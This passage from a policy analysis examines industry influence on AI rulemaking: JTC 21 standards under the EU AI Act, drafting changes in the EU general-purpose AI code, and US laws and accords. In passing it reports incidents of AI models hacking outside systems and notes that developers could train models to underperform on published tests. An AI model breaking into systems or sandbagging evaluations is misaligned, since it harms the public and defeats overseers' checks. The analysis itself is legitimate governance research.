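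A year later, the Commission pointed the Ombudsman to a March 2025 survey of JTC 21's experts, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. This seems to contradict the Commission's earlier statement that industry had the majority.

Industry's share of the members may depend on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 24 consultants as industry, and without them companies fall from a majority to 38%. The Commission didn't say whether the survey's "independents" included consultants, or how many members had responded, and the full results are on a platform that only participants can open. Even a complete list of names wouldn't show whether a consultant is a retired engineer with no clients or someone a technology company pays to attend.

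### Who does the work and who votes

Seat counts don't measure how much each member contributes, which can range from writing half the standard to never opening the documents. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. If three of those five worked for one company, that company would employ most of the writers even if the full membership list looked balanced.

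People who seem to represent different countries may also have the same employer. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described seeing people from seven countries support the same view, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from one company defend each other's comments on behalf of different countries. This matters when a chair has to judge whether a committee has reached consensus.

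These accounts come from about a dozen people, several of them anonymous, who spoke to a group that campaigns against corporate power. They show that coordination happens but not how often. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee at the time and had less reason to exaggerate, also said that large companies have a resource advantage even when non-profits do everything they can.

*Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of 23 organisations that develop AI, found that the imbalance of influence on standards affected smaller firms as well as civil society. It recommended making participation easier, supporting small firms financially and extending the deadlines. Firms that have to comply with a law would like more time, so their view of the deadlines is less persuasive than their account of who can afford to attend. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had described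 similar obstacles for civil society in 2023, when the drafting had hardly begun.

Olson's theory predicts this result, because a small firm would gain too little from a better standard to justify sending someone to the meetings. JTC 21 is therefore divided partly between large and small organisations, and consumer groups sometimes have allies among companies.

National bodies cast the votes, so the committees that set their positions may matter more than JTC 21's own membership. Companies made up more than half of the members of the national AI committees that Corporate Europe Observatory could examine.

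| National body | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| AFNOR (France) | More than half | 4% |
| BSI (United Kingdom) | More than half | 2 of 89 members |
| The Dutch body | 30 of 52 members | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches |

The British figures matter less for the final result because, since 2023, only bodies from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area can decide on standards the Commission has requested, though British experts can still help write them.

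Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position its national committee agreed on, so Microsoft doesn't control Ireland's vote. But someone who has the time to chair a group, draft its position and answer questions in the meeting will often influence what the group agrees to. In February 2024 the Irish body held a JTC 21 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission saw no problem with this, noting that the national host chooses the venue and that the next plenary was at a university.

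A complete record of attendance and votes would not be enough to prove that companies had captured a committee, because an outsider would also have to see what the companies' engineers asked for and what they got.

### The dispute over the meaning of risk

The best-documented dispute concerned the definition of risk. ISO, the main international standards body, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. If a bank's software wrongly rejected loan applications from immigrants, the bank could treat this under ISO's definition as a risk of fines and bad publicity, and weigh it against the money the software saves. The AI Act is concerned with the harm to the rejected applicants.

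The definition reached JTC 21 through ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. European committees often adopt international standards unchanged, which saves time and lets companies follow one set of rules everywhere. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the Act's quality management requirements. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the editor for the same item at JTC 21.

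Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with how a company organises itself, while the Act deals with products that may hurt people. The same expert said that nobody had challenged the definition of risk at the international level until the question came up in Europe. The argument delayed the quality management standard by more than a year. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for that part of the Act, and JTC 21 wrote its own standard.

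The companies got part of what they wanted. ETUC reported in September 2025 that national bodies had also accepted a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, by 21 votes to none with five abstentions. Companies can use the standard but will need to do more to meet the Act's requirements.

The public interest largely prevailed in this dispute, even though it was about a technical definition, where most of the theories expect industry to be strongest. But the text of the law supported the consumer groups and unions, and the Commission could refuse to publish the result. It would have been much harder for them to win an argument about a number that the Act leaves open, such as an acceptable error rate.

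### What civil society changed in the drafts

Changes that civil society made to the text of the drafts are harder to find. In April 2025, invited civil society organisations questioned the editors of the risk management standard at an online workshop. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June and submitted comments on the risk management and quality management drafts. The risk management draft received more than 1,300 comments, and the quality management draft more than 1,100. The experts later had to address over 400 requests to reconsider their decisions on the risk management draft.

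It isn't possible to tell from these figures whose comments succeeded. Researchers compare drafts with comments for American rules, but outsiders can't do this for JTC 21 because its working documents are confidential. The civil society members interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory believed they were making a positive difference. They may well be right, but they understandably want to think so.

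An early draft of the risk management standard had an annex listing the risks that AI can pose. In 2025 the committee moved the list into a separate document and set it aside, with the stated aim of finishing the main standard sooner. Work on the list was due to resume in 2026. Without it, a company has more freedom to decide which harms to look for, so the standard offers the public less than the early draft did. There is no evidence that industry asked for the change.

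Pressure for speed also led the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work to change the procedure in October 2025. It told JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish six late drafts, and it allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if national bodies approved it at the public enquiry. ETUC reported that November that some of the committee's experts had objected. The chair wrote a plan to address their concerns.

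Skipping the vote would most affect people who have no other way to take part. CEN and CENELEC (2025) said that if a standard goes straight to publication, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A parent who correctly pointed out a flaw in the rules for school software could therefore still see it published in the standard. The small groups also favour people who already attended regularly, although the full working groups still see the drafts before the enquiry.

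The committee has not used the shortcut every time. It reviewed all the enquiry comments on the quality management standard and then sent the text to a formal vote, according to CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

### Who can read the standards

Standards bodies usually sell their documents, so someone who wants to know what a law requires may have to buy several. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, and they went to court. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them overrides the standards bodies' commercial interests.

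The Commission interprets this ruling narrowly. It says a standard becomes part of EU law only after it appears in the Official Journal, so the right of access doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. The public can therefore read a standard free of charge only after it can no longer be changed. People can see the draft during the enquiry, but not the earlier arguments about it.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to require publication of experts' employers, consultants' clients and meeting minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's claim not to be responsible for the process was difficult to reconcile with recent court rulings. One of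 those rulings, from 2016, requires the Commission to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail.

The Commission replied that it was doing so. It also rejected applying the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude every company that sells AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge.

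That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but not against naming their employers. A list showing that an expert works for Google would exclude nobody and would let the other members see when seven national delegates worked for the same company. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

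Anjinho was still dissatisfied in April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public could see minutes and membership lists, and she asked for a meeting.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, also encouraged the Commission to press for more open procedures and suggested how. The suggestions are not binding, and most of the drafting is already over, so any new openness will probably benefit later standards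 more than the current ones.

### Should the Commission write the rules itself?

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the committee's standards are late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights. A company that follows those specifications gets the same presumption of compliance as it would from a harmonised standard.

Critics of the committee, including the legal scholar Karen Yeung, favour this option. Officials answer to commissioners, whom the European Parliament can dismiss, while a private committee's experts answer mostly to their employers. Member states would have to vote on the specifications, and anyone could read them for free. How much discrimination to accept in hiring software is a political choice, and the people who make it should have to defend it in public.

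The Commission has said it prefers to rely on the committee because standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It also has few people who could write the standards itself. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with the drafts' level of detail, scope and structure. Finding gaps in a draft takes less expertise than writing a replacement, and officials who needed technical help would probably turn to the same companies. Their meetings with those companies could be even harder for outsiders to follow than JTC 21's.

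The Commission could also set only the few limits that depend on public values and let the committee work out how to measure them. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its credibility depends on that threat. If companies believe the Commission will never write its own rules, they can more safely defend a weak standard, because the only alternative is no standard.

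### The standards are late, and so is the law

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. By the middle of 2026, the quality management standard was at its formal vote and the risk management standard was in public enquiry until the end of July. The bias standard was further behind, with a working draft circulated in March. JTC 21 met again in Switzerland from 6 to 9 October 2026, and a notice CEN and CENELEC published later that month described the work as in the "final stretch" before publication.

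The delay to the standards became a reason to delay the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start only when standards or other support were ready, subject to final deadlines. The July 2026 amendment to the Act replaced this with fixed dates. Systems used in areas such as hiring and education have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws has until August 2028. For machinery, the main technical requirements will move from the AI Act to the separate law on machines (EUROGIP, *The European Trade Union Confederation’s position on the adoption of the Omnibus*, 2026).

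Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 down because they preferred international standards. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical experts for the delays. A committee that has to resolve more than 1,300 comments on one draft can be slow even if nobody is stalling, and civil society's comments take time too. But the Commission's original proposal would have given companies a reason to prolong the drafting, since each extra month could have postponed their duties by a month. The fixed dates remove most of that incentive, unless companies expect another postponement.

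The delay has dissatisfied both people who want stricter rules and some who think the rules are already too strict. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) considers the high-risk requirements excessive and argues that Brussels has only postponed them instead of fixing them. Still, the delay itself benefits companies that object to the requirements. Someone whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection planned under the original timetable, however good the eventual standard is.

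## How the EU code for general-purpose AI changed between drafts

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025, so outsiders can see which words changed. Because JTC 21's drafts are confidential, the code is a better place to look for industry influence on technical detail.

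### What the code does in law

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), the experts who drafted the code, write in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission's AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including an absence of financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The group received 427 submissions before it started writing, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

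The code is voluntary. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), signing it reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty but doesn't create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) points out that such a company must show that its own methods work equally well, which takes more effort. The paper adds that the Commission can make the code the official benchmark for all companies, including those that haven't signed.

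Companies still had some bargaining power because they could refuse to sign, and a code that no large developer had signed would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the final text was ready.

### Who could talk to the drafters

The Commission says over 1,000 stakeholders contributed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, says more than 1,000 expressed interest and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Only model developers received invitations to special workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Fifteen of these companies, nearly half, were American.

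The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office usually took the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute or type comments, but could respond with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

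Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other organisations did outnumber developers, but a developer's engineer can explain in a small workshop why a test won't work, while a charity in a meeting of hundreds may not even get its question read out.

The AI Act gave the AI Office a legal basis for treating developers differently. The Office may invite them to help draw up a code, while civil society and others may only support the process. The drafters also needed to know how developers test their models. However, participants said the AI Office promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops and never did, which is harder to justify.

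Access seems to have become more unequal near the end of the drafting. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a few leading American companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and seen the latest text when others had not. Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director and may have been well informed, but their article doesn't document the meetings.

The investigation also criticised the three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to a company that works closely with several developers, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem from a democratic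 point of view.

The Commission did not reply to Corporate Europe Observatory before publication. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two groups took their complaint to the European Ombudsman in June and said they still had no response. In March, the drafters had written that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible".

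### What changed

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second and third drafts | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Six, including "large-scale discrimination" | Discrimination is compulsory in the second draft and optional in the third | Four named risks, plus a search for others |
| Outside evaluators before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Outsiders assess the risks more broadly | Outsiders run "model evaluations", with two exceptions |
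| Publication | Full safety policies and reports, with redactions | Publication tied to what is needed to manage risk | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |

It is harder to find out who wanted each change. Participants sent their comments through surveys, and only some have made theirs public. The best evidence of what companies asked for comes from leaked papers and an industry document in the German parliament's lobby register, so it leaves out any requests that nobody leaked or registered.

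### The list of risks

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by the same experts, listed six risks: cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated compulsory risks from "additional risks for consideration", but kept discrimination among the compulsory ones. Google and Microsoft then sent EU governments papers arguing, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk, and the third draft made it one.

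The identical wording suggests that the two companies had coordinated or had copied from the same source. The change matches their request, but that doesn't show that they persuaded the drafters, who had a legal reason for it. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and discrimination against job applicants arguably falls outside that definition because a fairly primitive model can do it too. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow, since the Act's own preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples.

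Companies also disagreed about the list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a public summary of the company's comments on the first draft, objected that "remote and speculative risks" were already too prominent, and traced this to definitions that some large developers had proposed. If that is right, those developers influenced the list before drafting began, by publishing their own safety policies on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Comparing drafts can't detect such influence, just as it missed most of the advantage firms had at the SEC.

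After the third draft, civil society groups wrote in protest to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament told her of their "great concern" about the loophole. The final text partly restored what the groups had lost by requiring developers to at least consider discrimination and privacy. This matches what the critics wanted, though again nobody has shown that their letters caused it. On discrimination, the final text is still weaker than the first draft because a company can rule the risk out.

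The final code still lists manipulation as a risk but defines it more narrowly. The first draft included "loss of trust in the media" and the "oversimplification of knowledge", which a popular chatbot might cause without anyone intending it. The European Commission's final text covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour. It also places the automation of AI research under loss of control instead of listing it as a separate risk.

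### Outside evaluators

Under the first draft, developers were to ensure enough independent testing before release, and outsiders might also review the developers' evidence, safeguards and safety policies. The draft left much of this open and included a question for readers about how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry", meaning the small number of qualified evaluators.

By the second draft, the code's provisions on outside assessment had become firm enough to alarm companies. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, the unsigned paper in the German lobby register, objected to "mandatory third-party risk assessments" because they could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. It added that "independent testing should be preferred".

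The final text is close to that request. Outsiders must test the model, but the developer doesn't have to let them judge whether its overall case for releasing the model is sound. Suppose a test shows that a model helps novices with a dangerous procedure, and the developer argues that its filters will block such requests. Under the broader version, outsiders could have assessed that argument as well as the test. The match suggests that the request influenced the text, but the shortage of evaluators could also reasonably explain the change, since judging the whole case for release takes more expertise than running a test.

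The requirements for outside evaluation of released models became stronger between drafts. The first draft said that access for independent researchers "could include" protection from retaliation. The final text requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This doesn't apply if the model counts as no riskier than one already accepted as safe. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules give researchers some protection that companies had little commercial reason to want.

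The clearest sign of outside influence comes from researchers. The first draft required "high scientific rigour" and asked readers how to define it. That November, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed four qualities for a good evaluation and named the code's drafters among their intended readers. The final text requires three of them:

- internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate for the conditions of the test
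- external validity, meaning that it predicts how the model behaves elsewhere
- reproducibility, meaning that others can repeat the test and get the same result

These are ordinary scientific terms, so their appearance in both texts proves little. But both texts also recommend "controlling for confounding variables and mitigating spurious correlation", and they share several other similar phrases. Two groups would be unlikely to choose all those words independently, so the drafters probably used the paper, or both texts drew on an earlier source.

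This textual evidence is stronger than the evidence for any of the companies' requests, and it concerns the kind of detail on which most theories expect industry to have the most success. But Paskov and colleagues worked at research institutes, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work, so the case fits Jack Walker's account of patrons better than it fits an explanation based on public pressure. Their fourth proposal, that different organisations should be able to run the same test easily on their own systems, did not become a requirement.

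### What developers must publish and report

Under the first draft, developers would have published their safety policies and their reports on each model. They could have removed commercial secrets only if disclosure would do the company harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The final text reduced publication to summaries, and developers no longer had to weigh commercial secrecy against the public benefit.

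The lobby-register paper had asked for almost exactly this limit. It called the second draft's demands for public transparency "excessive" and said they should be "necessary and bound to an explicit objective in the AI Act". The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and the final text ties publication to those two purposes. But the Act does not require these companies to publish their risk reports, so a cautious lawyer in the AI Office could have recommended the same limit even without the paper.

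The paper also opposed the second draft's key performance indicators, which would have given officials specific ways to check whether a company had kept a commitment. The third draft dropped them and said it had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. As the paper argued, a poorly chosen indicator can reward the wrong behaviour, but without indicators, officials have to judge whether a company's explanation is good enough.

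Industry didn't get everything it asked for. The paper argued that six-monthly reports would distract essential staff, but developers must still update the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The final text also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, where the first draft repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay". Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

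The deadline for reporting on a model also changed, though less noticeably. Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received the report before the company decided to release the model. The final text lets the company send it on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. It isn't clear who asked for this change, but it means officials may first read the full safety case after the public has started using the model.

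### Who signed, and what has happened since

Companies had complained throughout that the code went too far. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft said its requirements went beyond the Act. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the American government also complained in a letter to the Commission. Businesses also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, but it refused at that point, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

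The day after the code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI said they were still studying it (Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*). Within weeks most large Western developers had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, and the leading Chinese developers did not sign. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the code in August 2025.

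The companies may have signed because the drafters conceded enough to satisfy them, or they may have been exaggerating their objections. Nemitz and Oueslati favour the second explanation, and compare the companies to carmakers that call each new emissions limit impossible and then meet it. Both could be true, since a company willing to sign still has good reason to ask for concessions first.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until a year later. It can now demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, withdraw a model from the market, or fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

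Little public evidence yet shows how the Commission is using these powers. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, predicted that the AI Office would enforce the rules gradually, concentrating on some subjects before others. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and officials who persuade a company to repeat a weak test may never announce that they did so. A lack of publicised fines therefore doesn't show whether companies are complying.

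### How much the companies still decide

The final text still leaves tests and thresholds largely to developers. In the first draft, the experts raised the possibility of common tiers and asked whether there was "already a nascent standard or a consensus forming", but they evidently didn't find one they were willing to impose.

The exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one gives developers further discretion. It covers both the public summary and outside evaluation. The exemption makes sense for a smaller version of a model that has already passed. But a company can also use a model released before the code existed as the comparison, if it knows enough about that model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. That older model may never have gone through the code's full assessment.

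The final text gives companies less discretion than the first draft in one respect. Under the first draft, a company that had reached its own stopping point could continue by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The final text drops this exception and allows the company to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, although the company still defines "acceptable".

Gardhouse and colleagues credit the code with extensive demands on misuse and cybersecurity, but warn that developers' discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. How much it weakens them will depend on the AI Office, which needs enough engineers to recognise when developers have chosen thresholds that suit themselves.

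Independent experts drafted the code through a different process from JTC 21's. They finished in about ten months, only about two months late, and published their drafts. No company employee edited the text, and anyone can read it for free. The code's rules on outside testing and protection from retaliation are probably stricter than a committee with an industry majority would have agreed to by consensus.

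On thresholds, the code looks much the same as JTC 21's standards, which may also leave companies to set many of their own limits. The comparison is imperfect because the code and the standards regulate different things. But independent experts left the same gap in the code, so industry's seats on a committee can't be the whole explanation. Neither the experts nor the engineers had a mandate from voters to decide how much risk is acceptable.

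## Who is writing the rules for testing and auditing AI in the United States

American state legislators have a mandate from voters, and in 2024 California's legislature used it to pass SB 1047, which would have let a court decide whether an AI developer had taken enough care before releasing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later California adopted SB 53, under which each large developer writes its own safety rules and the state checks whether it follows them. The federal government asks for less, and compliance is voluntary.

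### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a disaster, such as mass deaths or a cyber-attack that did $500 million of damage. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. A state agency would have written binding rules for those audits, with the approval of a new nine-member board.

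Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and told Governor Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One amendment dropped a proposed state office for advanced models. Another stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Developers therefore helped weaken the bill's enforcement before it reached Newsom.

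Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models, when a small one in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of any threshold based on computation. But SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so this can't have been his only objection.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

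| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Who writes the safety plan | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Legal limit on releasing a dangerous model | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
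| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The legislature set some rules itself in SB 53. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it uses, how it decides to release a model and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model, and it can't punish employees who report a catastrophic danger. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But the developer decides what evidence would show that its model could cause one, how long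 to look for that evidence and how much risk to accept.

In the earlier example of the laboratory study, a model raises novices' success at a dangerous procedure from 10% to 15%, and the company's own framework requires extra safeguards only at 20%. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that releasing the model was unreasonable even though the company's plan allowed it. Under SB 53, the company has probably complied because it followed its framework.

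The penalties are also small for the largest companies. A fine of $1 million is 0.002% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. The European Union could fine the same company $1.5 billion.

A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required an outside audit every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The removal suited developers, although the amended text doesn't show who asked for it.

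*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is the fullest defence of SB 53's design. Ziosi wants the law to produce evidence first, because AI changes so quickly that rules may be wrong if written early and useless if written late. Companies know most about their models, so they write the safety practices and disclose the results, and the state verifies their claims. California still has to settle which companies the law covers, how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports deserve attention first, and companies usually have the advantage on these details.

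The weak part of this plan is verification. California can compare a company's conduct with its framework, but SB 53 doesn't give the state a laboratory or a right to test an unreleased model. Ziosi accepts that the state needs more people who can evaluate models. Such people are scarce, and they move between employers. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports. California will therefore often have to check companies with the help of people who have worked for them or may do so next. These moves don't show that the report is biased, and the state probably gained from its new recruit.

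New York will put its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises and inspects banks and insurers. Ziosi reports that Illinois has also followed California's approach.

Public concern helped get these laws passed. Legislators in both states were also willing to ban unreasonably dangerous AI releases, but neither ban got past the governor. Technology companies had lobbied both governors, and California's governor had a further reason for caution because many of the companies are based in the state.

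### Federal tests that companies can decline

The federal testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has testing agreements with most of the leading American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, nearly two years before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The tests give officials experience they couldn't get from published papers.

However, a developer can stop taking part. Companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials who want access to the next model therefore have some reason not to embarrass the company over the current one.

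On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor reported that they finished it by the 1 August deadline and arranged to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. The thresholds are classified. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms.

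On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories, which range from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, seldom agree. They warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller developers and "enable regulatory capture". They also said Congress needed to see it before writing its own law.

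There is a decent argument for classifying a threshold. If officials published the exact hacking tasks that would worry them, a developer could train its model to do badly on those tasks, and a hostile government would learn what the United States could detect. These risks are a reason to hide the test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide who runs the review, how long it lasts and what happens to a model that does badly. The signatories made roughly this distinction, accepting that the government might withhold some parts but asking for the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details".

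The secrecy also keeps independent scientists from arguing about details such as whether the threshold is too high, because only officials and perhaps some developers have seen the number. Wagner's theory of information capture concerns outsiders who are overwhelmed by technical material, but here outsiders have none to read.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September followed weeks of unusual public attention to AI risk and a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that developers of advanced models should have:

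1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

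Some of this could be useful, because an auditor who reports to a board committee can get a warning to the board even when an executive doesn't want to hear it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

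Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented this as a deliberate choice to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The accord does not rule out later laws. In the meantime, Mascellino reports, the companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, so they will write the standards they must follow.

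Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both described the accord as a start. They may want different things to follow it, since Amodei has campaigned for slower AI development.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first dates, which the companies and the White House set on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it now owns. There is no deadline for auditors to complete any work.

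The White House statement refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This probably means that each company will write its own standards. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will check. An auditor normally wants to know the criteria before agreeing on the scope of work and the fee, though the order may do no harm if the auditor spends January preparing.

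The government's AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its deadline is therefore about 12 February. It has asked the president's scientific advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models. By the time the task force finishes, six companies should already be using minimum standards, and officials who want different ones will have to explain why the companies should start again.

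### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace all this with a law, but it has been unable to agree on one. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus as "elusive" and said technological progress had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

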